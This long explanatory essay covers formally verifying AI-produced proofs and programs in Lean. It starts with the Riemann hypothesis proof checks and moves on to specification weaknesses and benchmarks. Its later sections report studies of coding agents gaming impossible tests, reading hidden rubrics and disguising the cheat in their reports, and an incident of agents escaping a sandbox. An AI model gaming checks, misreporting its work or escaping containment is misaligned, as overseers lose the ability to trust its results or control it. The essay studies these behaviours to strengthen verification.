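On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times expected the review to take weeks. It took one day, largely because the reviewers had no new definitions to study. They knew what Mathlib's statement meant before they saw the proof, so the rest of the work was computation.

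### Old Lean, new checkers

Alpöge's code compiles with Lean 4.33.1 and the matching version of Mathlib. Keeping those versions preserves the meaning of the statement, but that August release of Lean has known problems, including the bug that allowed Trail of Bits' nonsensical Fermat proof. If a proof relied on a flaw in that release, recompiling it with the same release might not expose the problem.

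Exporting the proof avoids this difficulty because newer programs can check the export even though they could not compile the original files. Sutherland ran the Comparator from Lean 4.36.0, a con-leche built with that version, and nanoda, which does not run on Lean. A proof that depended on a flaw in 4.33.1 would have had to pass all three as well. Even if the old version had garbled the export, the likely result would have been a missing theorem or an invalid proof, which the newer checkers would have rejected.

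### How independent the checks were

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and another Anthropic model had helped to find the proof. A sceptic could worry that the agent had misreported a result, so Sutherland published his logs, commands and file hashes to let anyone repeat the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file. According to Xataka, a separate, isolated rebuild at MIT also matched byte for byte.

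These repetitions make a false log or a tampered copy very unlikely. They add little evidence that the proof is valid, because running the same compiler on the same source should give the same file whether or not the proof is valid. The evidence for validity comes from the variety of checkers, since different people wrote nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche. Because lean4lean read the compiled files directly, its result does not depend on the exporter.

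The two programs that compared the statements are separate implementations, but they are less independent of each other because both come from the project that develops Lean. This matters less than it might for another theorem, since a person can also read the one-line definition and inspect the export.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that he had only just created con-leche when the proof appeared, after a summer in which people had found several bugs in Lean's kernel. On 30 July he had asked Claude to help him build a different checker, which would justify each of its steps in set theory, but he abandoned it because it was too slow. Con-leche instead comes with a general proof that it never accepts a false theorem, so users have less need to trust its author or any AI system that helped him.

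Breitner considers it only a theoretical danger that an AI agent would secretly exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, because he has not seen one do this without explicit instructions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's `apply?` proofs are a partial counterexample, although they relied on a flaw outside the kernel. Faking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been much harder, because the agent would have needed a proof that exploited a flaw in every checker.

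According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong is approximately zero. This seems reasonable for the classical Riemann hypothesis, but the joint statement does not cover the meaning of the other four theorems. Sutherland's tools matched them to the challenge, but readers who want to rely on the result for Dirichlet L-functions would also need to know who has reviewed its statement.

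### When the claimant supplies the formal statement

Most of the mathematical results OpenAI announced in 2026 are harder for outsiders to assess. On 20 May it announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n.

A challenge file for this problem came after the disproof. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a project called *ErdosUnitDistanceComparator* for checking the result with Comparator. According to its description, the project is independent and covers the "uniform-constant" version of the conjecture. It credits the formalised disproof to Alpöge, so a successful check would confirm his argument and not necessarily OpenAI's original one. The project has to depend on the package that contains the proof, since Comparator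 needs a submission to check, but a reader should make sure that the challenge file itself doesn't import definitions from that package.

On 1 August, OpenAI followed with results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including several from Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes these announcements as impressive but no substitute for a systematic study, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems it tried.

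In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and this version allows an outside force to act on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related work that day, showing that a smooth outside force can make some equations for fluids break down after a finite time. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* cites the BBC as reporting that people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the Riemann hypothesis.

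The largest release, in October, contained 722 papers. Xena says around 45 per cent of them have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but elsewhere counts 290 theorems with formal proofs. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Proof assistants catch this kind of mistake, but three cases are too few to measure the benefit.

Lean did not prevent the mismatches between papers and code described earlier. OpenAI's repository for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture includes a Comparator challenge, but the challenge states only a corollary. Comparator can confirm that OpenAI proved this corollary, but it can't detect that the paper's title result is missing because it doesn't read the paper.

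By 12 November nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's four tests to the release. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures and stressed that anyone could run the tests. Compiling and checking the files mostly takes computing time, but comparing the 290 formal statements with the theorems in the papers requires experts in many fields. For the Riemann hypothesis, that comparison was already complete.

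Almost nobody can do this comparison for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the group definitions behind its statement. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is plausible because one wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false. But it is uncomfortable that readers must then rely on the proof to justify the statement as well.

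### Understanding and the prize

Certification established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to know why. Alpöge's note originally described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. He later apologised for the figure, which had been a joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He has said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said nobody fully understands it yet.

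Others have started to explain the proof. Within two days of the release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft guide to its mathematical methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Astra's far smaller solutions to the Erdős problems are at a similar stage. Bloom calls his summaries placeholders until experts write conventional papers. While working through the disproof of problem 1, he recast its matrices in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. A more natural version makes no difference to a kernel's check of a valid proof, but mathematicians may need one to apply the idea elsewhere.

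The rules for the $1 million prize also require more than a correct proof. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must appear in a refereed journal or a similar outlet, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians in that time. The institute considers an award only after that, with the help of a committee of experts. It has awarded one prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture. He had put his proof online more than seven years earlier, and he declined the money.

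On 22 November 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. HeadTopics later reported in *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* that the institute had moved it to a category called "Active problems". That article wrongly attributes the proof to Michael Atiyah, so its other details need confirmation. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that there was no decision on the prize and that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

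The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that Alpöge's proof is formally verified and calls the announcement historic. It concedes that formal verification was far less developed when the institute wrote the rules, but defends the principles behind them: correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It also sees value in evaluating the proof without hurry. The present rules require two years to pass after publication, so the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028, even if a readable paper appeared immediately.

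## Specifications fixed before AI-written programs

A generator can write programs as well as proofs, and the same method can check them. Someone first fixes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The generator then supplies the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Lean needs few additions for this because it is also a programming language. The program is a definition, the specification is one or more theorems about it, and the kernel checks the proofs.

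Most specifications have two parts. A precondition describes the inputs that the program must handle, and a postcondition describes how the output must relate to the input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) gives the example of removing the element at position k from an array s. Positions start at 0, so the precondition is that k is less than the size of s. The postcondition requires that the result is one element shorter than s, that the elements before position k are unchanged, and that every element after position k has moved one place to the left. If s is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k is 2, the result must be [1, 2, 4, 5]. The first requirement rules out [1, 2, 4], the second rules out [2, 2, 4, 5], and the third rules out [1, 2, 4, 4].

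A generator with write access could weaken this specification by dropping a clause of the postcondition. It could also narrow the precondition to k < size − 1, and the program could then do anything when a user asked it to remove the last element.

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code, for computers that have to run programs from sources they don't trust. The receiving computer sets a safety policy, for example that a program may touch only the memory it has been given. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver uses the program and the policy to work out what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. A proof about a different program or a looser policy fails this check, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the producer. A program can satisfy such a policy without doing anything useful.

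### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and writes this challenge file:

```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry
theorem sort_sorted (l : List Nat) : (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := sorry
```

The first line is a definition hole for the program. The second requires every element of the output to be less than or equal to each later one. A submission can fill the hole like this:

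```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

This program returns the empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no elements that could be out of order, so the theorem is true and easy to prove, and Comparator would accept it. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. One more theorem repairs this:

```
theorem sort_perm (l : List Nat) : (sort l).Perm l := sorry
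```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, with each number appearing equally often in both. If the theorem required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and still satisfy it.

The two theorems together determine the output completely, because a list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement. (A list of people sorted by age may have more than one, since two people of the same age could appear in either order.) But the theorems don't determine how the program works. A program could try rearrangements of the input until it found a sorted one. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. If the program first stored all the rearrangements, it would run out of memory.

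No theorem about `sort` in this form could exclude the slow program. In Lean, two functions that give the same output for every input are provably equal, so any theorem about a fast `sort` also holds for a slow one. To state a limit on running time, the author has to represent the program's steps explicitly, for instance by making the function return the number of comparisons it made. Otherwise, people have to measure speed and memory use by running the program.

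The program that runs can also differ from the one the kernel checked, because a submission can use the annotations mentioned earlier to replace its own functions in the compiled code. A generator could prove both theorems about a correct `sort` and make the compiled program run a different function instead. Anyone planning to run a generated program should therefore forbid or inspect these annotations.

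### What the lean-zip theorem requires

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a larger example. Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean with minimal human guidance. The result is called lean-zip. A verified version of zlib's compression format was not new, since Senjak (2018), in *An Implementation of Deflate in Coq*, had already described one. But de Moura had not expected a general-purpose model to manage it yet. With shorter names, the main theorem is:

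```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Claude proved that compressing any data smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original. The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. Claude used a counter to bound the number of steps and chose a limit that was sufficient to finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

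A program that compresses nothing also satisfies the theorem:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, so the round trip gives back the original. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or readable by other software, nor does it require `decompress` to handle files that another program has compressed.

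Before the proofs were written, the Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite, which a program that returned its input unchanged would have failed. Claude also proved round-trip theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression format at the core of zlib. In February 2026 it was still working on a faster version and a proof that this version is equivalent to the first. The tests are the main evidence in de Moura's account that the program follows the real zlib format, and they cover only the inputs that somebody chose.

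A theorem that the output follows the DEFLATE format would ensure compatibility but not compression, because DEFLATE allows a compressor to store data unchanged, as zlib does at level 0. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification* (Deutsch, 1996) promises efficiency comparable to the best general-purpose methods then available, and a fixed limit on intermediate storage. The efficiency promise is hard to turn into a theorem because no lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two files would have to share a compressed version.

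People measure compression on sample data. ImperialViolet (2026), a programming blog, compares several compressors on 64 megabytes of Lean source code by the space they save and their decompression speed. The DEFLATE compression format is not fully precise. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* reports that Nayuki wrote a decompressor from the standard alone and found cases the standard does not settle, so anyone who formalises it has to choose how to handle them.

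The blog kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reports an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent look for faults. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did lead to two bugs outside the parts that the proofs cover:

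- The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives trusts the file size written in the archive. A 156-byte archive that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covers this part.
- Lean's runtime calculates how much memory an array needs by adding 24 bytes to its size. For sizes near 2⁶⁴ the sum wraps around to a small number, so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and may then write far more data than fits. This affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

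The search is weaker evidence for the round-trip theorem than it may seem. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs, even those with no theorems proved about them. But both bugs show the limits of the guarantee, since one was in code without a specification and the other was in the runtime, on which every compiled Lean program depends.

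Morrison's documentation for *lean-zip* lists further limitations. Streaming decompression does not limit the size of the output, so a small malicious file can expand until the program runs out of space unless the caller tracks the output size. The round-trip theorems do not cover this case because they apply only to files that the matching compressor produced.

### Benchmarks for verified programs

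Producing a verified program involves writing code, writing a specification and finding a proof, and a model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Four benchmarks test different combinations of the tasks. One is VERINA, the source of the array example. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 short programming problems to Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger set of problems in three languages for vericoding, which means generating verified code from a formal specification. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes its problems from open-source verification projects.

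| Benchmark | Problems | What the generator writes | What stops it from weakening the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | Code, specification and proof, separately or together | In the combined task, the proof must use the reference specification |
| CLEVER | 161 | A specification, code and two proofs | It must prove its specification equivalent to a reference written by people, and prove the code against the reference |
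| Vericoding | 12,504 | Code and proof | A program inserts its answers into a fixed template and scans them for known tricks |
| VeriSoftBench | 500 | Proof | The statement comes from the original project |

On VERINA, OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model in 2025. It wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the problems and a correct specification for 52.3 per cent, but found a proof for only 4.9 per cent in a single attempt. The best score on the combined task was 3.2 per cent. Proof search has since improved a great deal. Li and colleagues' prover, described earlier, reached 68.8 per cent in 2026, but that figure covers only proofs, for code and specifications the prover was given.

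VERINA grades a generated specification by comparing it with the reference to check that it accepts all correct programs and no incorrect ones. In the array example, the precondition k < size − 1 fails because it excludes a valid request to remove the last element, and k < size + 1 fails because it makes programs handle a position that doesn't exist. VERINA first tries to prove that the two specifications are equivalent, but provers could rarely prove or disprove this in 2025, so it usually uses test cases instead.

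CLEVER requires a proof of the agreement. Its designers wanted to avoid a weakness of FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark whose machine-written specifications sometimes accepted a program that always returned 0. They also avoided specifications that Lean can execute, because a model could submit a copy of one as its program. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

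The vericoding benchmark gives the model a finished specification. Off-the-shelf models solved 27 per cent of the problems in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 82 per cent in Dafny. Verus and Dafny pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs the steps written out. These rates are not a fair comparison of the languages, because about 4,000 of the roughly 6,400 Lean problems in the experiments came from FVAPPS and had no counterpart in the other two. *AlgoVeri* (2026) sets matching problems about classical algorithms in all three languages.

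Bursuc and colleagues based their scan partly on cheating strategies they had seen models use. Scanning text has the weaknesses described earlier, and the Lean template puts the model's helper code above the theorem, where it could redefine notation. Comparator could detect this if given the untouched template as the challenge file. The benchmark also includes some incomplete or contradictory specifications, because repairing specifications is part of ordinary verification work. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample and found a handful with trivial solutions.

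The problems in VeriSoftBench depend on definitions spread over many files. Provers had only modest success on them in February 2026 and did worse as the dependency chains grew longer. Good results on short, self-contained functions may therefore not carry over to large projects.

### Half the reference specifications were wrong

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the CLEVER evaluation with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The Claude agent completed 59 of the 161 problems, up from one in the original evaluation. The original evaluation used older models and a strict time limit, so not all of the increase is due to better models.

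The agents could also report that a task was impossible because of an error in the benchmark. From these reports, Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. People had written the specifications by hand, spending about 25 minutes on each, and had checked one another's work. Automated testing had previously flagged 18 of the benchmark's entries.

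Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 had errors in how they expressed the requirement in Lean. Fifteen of those used "and" where they needed "if … then". For example, someone might want a program whose result is greater than n whenever n is positive:

```
n > 0 ∧ result > n
n > 0 → result > n
```

The second line is correct. The first also requires n to be positive, which no program can ensure, so the specification cannot be met when n is 0. Twelve other specifications grouped parts of a formula incorrectly, as a misplaced bracket would. Another 21 were based on a misreading of the problem description.

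The agents often proved programs correct against a faulty specification. Claude did so 34 times, GPT-5.4 33 times and Kimi 24 times. This happened more often when the error had weakened the specification. In these cases, the successful proof did not reveal the error. Comparing two specifications exposed far more errors than trying to prove programs correct.

But CLEVER's comparison can also succeed for the wrong reason. If P and Q are the two specifications, the generator has to prove that, for every program f:

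```
(f meets P on every input) ↔ (f meets Q on every input)
```

If the specifications P and Q are each impossible to meet on at least one input, no program satisfies either one, so the equivalence is true even if P and Q are otherwise about different things. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or also requiring a program that provably meets each one.

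Other problems had faults that rewording could not easily fix. One asks for a program that finds the n-th prime number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Lean would need a proof that the search always ends, but nobody knows whether the sequence contains infinitely many primes. In 13 cases the description had more than one reasonable reading, and no generated specification matched the one in CLEVER. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list the possible readings of 105 problems, it wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched the reference.

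### Who writes the specification

The CLEVER references show that people can get a specification wrong even when they write it before the program. Writing it first does prevent the generator from choosing an easier target, so a successful proof shows that the program meets the specification those people wrote. They can still overlook mistakes for a long time. De Moura describes how a team verifying Rabia, a protocol that lets computers on a network reach agreement, found an inconsistency that two separate tools had missed in an earlier formal verification.

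In industry, the formal specification may describe a model of the product instead of the product. Engineers at Amazon Web Services wrote a Lean model of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They proved, for example, that the model denies a request whenever any rule forbids it. Customers use a separate implementation of Cedar, written in Rust. According to de Moura, about 100 million random tests each night compare the Rust code with the Lean model, and no version ships unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. The proof covers every request to the Lean model, but testing is the only evidence that the Rust code behaves the same way.

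If a model writes the specification from a description, a successful proof shows that the program does what the model took the description to mean. In Sosso and colleagues' experiments, Claude wrote a valid specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 feasible problems. The agents themselves judged whether each specification was a valid reading of the description, and the researchers inspected those judgements for evident errors. Claude's faulty specifications mostly lacked a requirement, much as a sorting specification might not require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. These errors are hard to notice because everything in the specification is correct and the proof succeeds.

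Someone can reduce this risk by reviewing the generated specification and freezing it before the model starts writing the program. If the model writes both together and nobody reviews either, the specification can end up describing whatever the program does.

The risk that a specification will repeat a program's bugs is greatest when the code already exists. Lean Squad, a system from GitHub's research group, examines a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems with almost no human work. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that it produced more than 1,200 theorems about three real codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Nobody outside the system chose the theorem statements. Suppose the code for removing an array element wrongly does nothing when that element is last. A model that reads only the code could write this behaviour into the specification and prove that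 the code has it, which would show that the model had understood the code but not that the code was correct.

A model can find a bug this way only if it writes down what the code should do and then finds that the code does something else. The bugs in the autopilot are therefore better evidence that Lean Squad is useful than the number of theorems is. Seeing the code may not help a model write a good specification. In the VERINA experiments, giving models the correct program improved their specifications little or made them worse.

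A specification that describes existing code becomes more valuable when someone wants to replace that code, because the specification is then fixed before the new version is written. De Moura recommends a related method in which a person and an AI system write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct. The AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same output. The slow program that tries every rearrangement could serve as the specification for a fast sorting program. The AI system could still submit the slow program unchanged, since it trivially gives the same output as itself, so the user also has to measure speed.

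### Why programs are harder to specify than theorems

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Program specifications often need their own definitions and can be longer than the code. In VERINA, the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. Some programs have no simpler description than the computation itself. Thakur and colleagues left out a problem about MD5, which calculates a short fingerprint of a file, partly because the specification would have to spell out the exact calculation. Reviewing such a specification takes about as much work as reviewing the program.

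Requirements also change, while a mathematical conjecture usually stays the same. Amazon is developing a verified compiler for Trainium, its AI training chip, and the project has about 200,000 lines of Lean. De Moura says the specification of the chip's instructions changes several times a week. The team can fix a specification only for a particular version, and each change may break proofs. An agent that repairs those proofs should not be allowed to edit the specification.

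Code changes even when its requirements stay the same. According to slides from Lean (2026), small edits to the code broke the proofs in earlier attempts to verify whole programs with Z3, an automatic solver that de Moura also created. Microsoft is now using Lean to verify SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, while engineers continue to optimise the code. De Moura says that maintaining the proofs is unavoidable but has remained manageable.

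A program's specification also depends on a formal account of how the program runs. SymCrypt's new code is in Rust, so the tool Aeneas translates it into Lean, and the proofs apply to the real library only if the translation is faithful. SampCert, a Lean project that protects personal data by adding random noise to statistics, does not use Lean's compiler. A custom program extracts the code that Amazon deploys, so users have to trust that program instead.

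In a project described by the security firm zkSecurity, AI agents write instructions for RISC-V processors without a compiler and prove in Lean that the instructions are correct. The proofs still need an accurate model of what each instruction does.

Some requirements need an even more detailed model. De Moura gives the example of an AI-written encryption library that returns the right answers but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the delays can learn about the key. A specification of the library's outputs can't exclude this leak, just as the two sorting theorems could not limit running time. The specification would have to describe which branches the program takes and which memory it reads, and someone would have to confirm that this description matches the processor.

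## AI outputs that have no complete formal specification

Much of what people ask AI systems to produce has no specification as precise as the one for sorting. Nobody knows how to state in Lean what makes a summary fair or an app easy to use. Even for ordinary software, people usually rely on a written description and some tests. Without a complete specification, no proof can show that the result is what the user wanted, but parts of the practice described so far still work.

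### What carries over to other checks

Checking a proof against a fixed statement has four useful features. Someone other than the generator writes the statement, the generator can't change it, the check doesn't depend on the generator, and any proof that passes is correct. Only the last feature requires a complete formal statement. The other three depend on who writes the criteria, where they are stored and who runs the check, so they can also apply to tests, rubrics (written grading criteria) and human review.

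| Check | How to stop the generator from changing the target | What can make the check less independent | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a fixed statement | Compare with a trusted copy | A flaw in the kernel or the checker | The statement follows from the permitted axioms |
| Tests | Run the original tests on a separate machine | The program can detect or interfere with the tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs |
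| Rubric | Keep the rubric and the grader out of reach | A grading model shares the generator's errors or follows instructions hidden in the output | The grader thought the output met the criteria |
| Human review | Agree on the criteria before seeing the output | The reviewer relies on the generator's account of its work | The reviewer found no serious fault |

Without the fourth feature, tests need to be kept secret from the generator to be most informative. A generator that has seen every test can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A target theorem can be public, because knowing the statement doesn't help a generator pass without a proof.

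### Coding agents and impossible tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take such shortcuts. It uses programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the instructions. For example, a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the instructions imply 4. The agents are told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

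OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve bugs in real software projects, when one expected value in the tests was wrong. It passed 54 per cent when the tests contradicted one another. On 103 shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases or interfered with how the tests compared results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes similar behaviour, as well as agents that reason about hidden tests when deciding what to submit.

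Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Edited the test file | Clearly explained the conflict after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
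| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Ozer and Nti registered their plan in advance for five of these models and added Kimi and Gemini later. The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts.

"Cheating" is a debatable word for some of these results. The instructions told agents to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and gave neither priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling agents to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Kimi usually explained what it had done and asked for a corrected test, so a user could easily have fixed the problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026)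 raises the related concern that an impossible task can lead an agent to treat the assignment as broken and repair it openly.

Clearer instructions don't always solve the problem. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-5's cheating rate on the shorter problems with contradictory tests fell from 92 per cent under loose instructions to 1 per cent under strict ones, but its rate on the larger tasks was 54 per cent even under strict instructions. Phan and colleagues also found that reminders to work honestly reduced cheating without eliminating it. In addition, users can settle in advance only the conflicts they foresee.

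The evidence on how task difficulty affects cheating is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 tasks, reports that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. These results may be compatible, since a complicated codebase makes it harder to cheat on an impossible task, while an agent that can easily complete a possible task has no need to cheat.

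Cheating rates can be much lower on ordinary benchmarks than on impossible tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports violations in 12 of the 49 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to pass on SWE-Bench Pro, but in none of the 96 that GPT-6 Astra appeared to pass. Because honest work cannot succeed on an impossible test, the results don't show how often an agent cheats in everyday use.

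### Read-only and hidden tests

Making the tests read-only enforces the rule that the generator can't change its target. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, this prevented test editing without the loss of legitimate performance that came with hiding the tests. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, agents edited the test file in only 27 of the 467 attempts with cheating, so protecting the file would have prevented cheating in at most 6 per cent of them.

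Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. An agent that can't see a wrong expected value will rarely match it, so the drop in cheating shows that the agents lost the opportunity to cheat, but not whether they would have taken it.

Developers can give agents some tests and hold back others for the final check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. For a database, the visible tests check features such as joining and grouping tables one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. The specification requires the combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

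Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation. For projects of more than 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test.

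The name "reward hacking gap" is too strong because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. An agent building a database may make an honest mistake in how its features interact. One agent in SpecBench, however, clearly gamed the tests by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Whatever its cause, the gap helps users decide whether to trust the visible tests.

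Another remedy is to let agents end a task by flagging it for human attention. Zhong and colleagues found that this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Rubrics and reviewers

A hidden rubric needs the same protection as hidden tests. In one of CheatBench's ten categories, the agent draws an image for a competition, and a file on the same machine reveals where the grading rubric is. Of the nine agents tested, three never tried to read the rubric and three tried every time. Removing access protects a rubric better than telling agents not to look. *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs, forbade cheating but allowed internet access in one experiment. A judging panel of nine language models flagged 20 to 36 per cent of the three stronger models'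 tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

Even a formal check can't show whether a generator did its own work. In another CheatBench category, agents are told to prove an open conjecture independently, with a supposed proof planted where they can find it. Agents broke the rules in 52 to 98 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. If the planted proof had been a valid Lean proof of a fixed statement, Comparator would have accepted a copy. A copy would be enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but not for someone testing the agent's ability.

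A generator can mislead reviewers by supplying a persuasive explanation with its output. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to detect cheating. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, an agent had claimed that a wrong result was needed for compatibility with older software.

Human reviewers who rely on an agent's report face a similar risk. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the agent acknowledged the conflict in its recorded reasoning in 97 per cent of the attempts in which it cheated, but explained it clearly in only 30 per cent of the final reports. Some reports described the special case in neutral technical terms, such as "compatibility value". A reviewer should therefore examine the output itself and run tests that the agent has not seen. But Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now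 produce more code than any developer can review.

### Why passing tests doesn't prove safety

A test checks one case, but a safety claim usually covers every case. Kang and Kim describe this difference with two terms from logic. A Σ₁ claim is that some number passes a finite check, so one example is enough to establish it. A Π₁ claim is that every number passes, so examples are not enough unless they cover every case. The claim that a program can be attacked is Σ₁, because one successful attack establishes it, and the claim that it can't be attacked is Π₁. The claim that a theorem has a proof is also Σ₁, with the proof as the example.

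They apply this distinction to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but the agents escaped through a package registry (a service for downloading software), and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. No finite list of successful tests could have shown that every route out was closed.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases by means of an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a program may send at most 10,000 requests and contains this code:

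```
if count < 10000 then
  count := count + 1
  send_request()
```

The invariant is that the number of requests sent is at most `count`, and `count` is at most 10,000. It holds at the start, when both numbers are 0. The program raises `count` before each request, and only if `count` is below 10,000. If no other part of the program sends requests, the invariant always holds, which proves that the program never sends more than 10,000 requests without anyone having to test different sequences of them.

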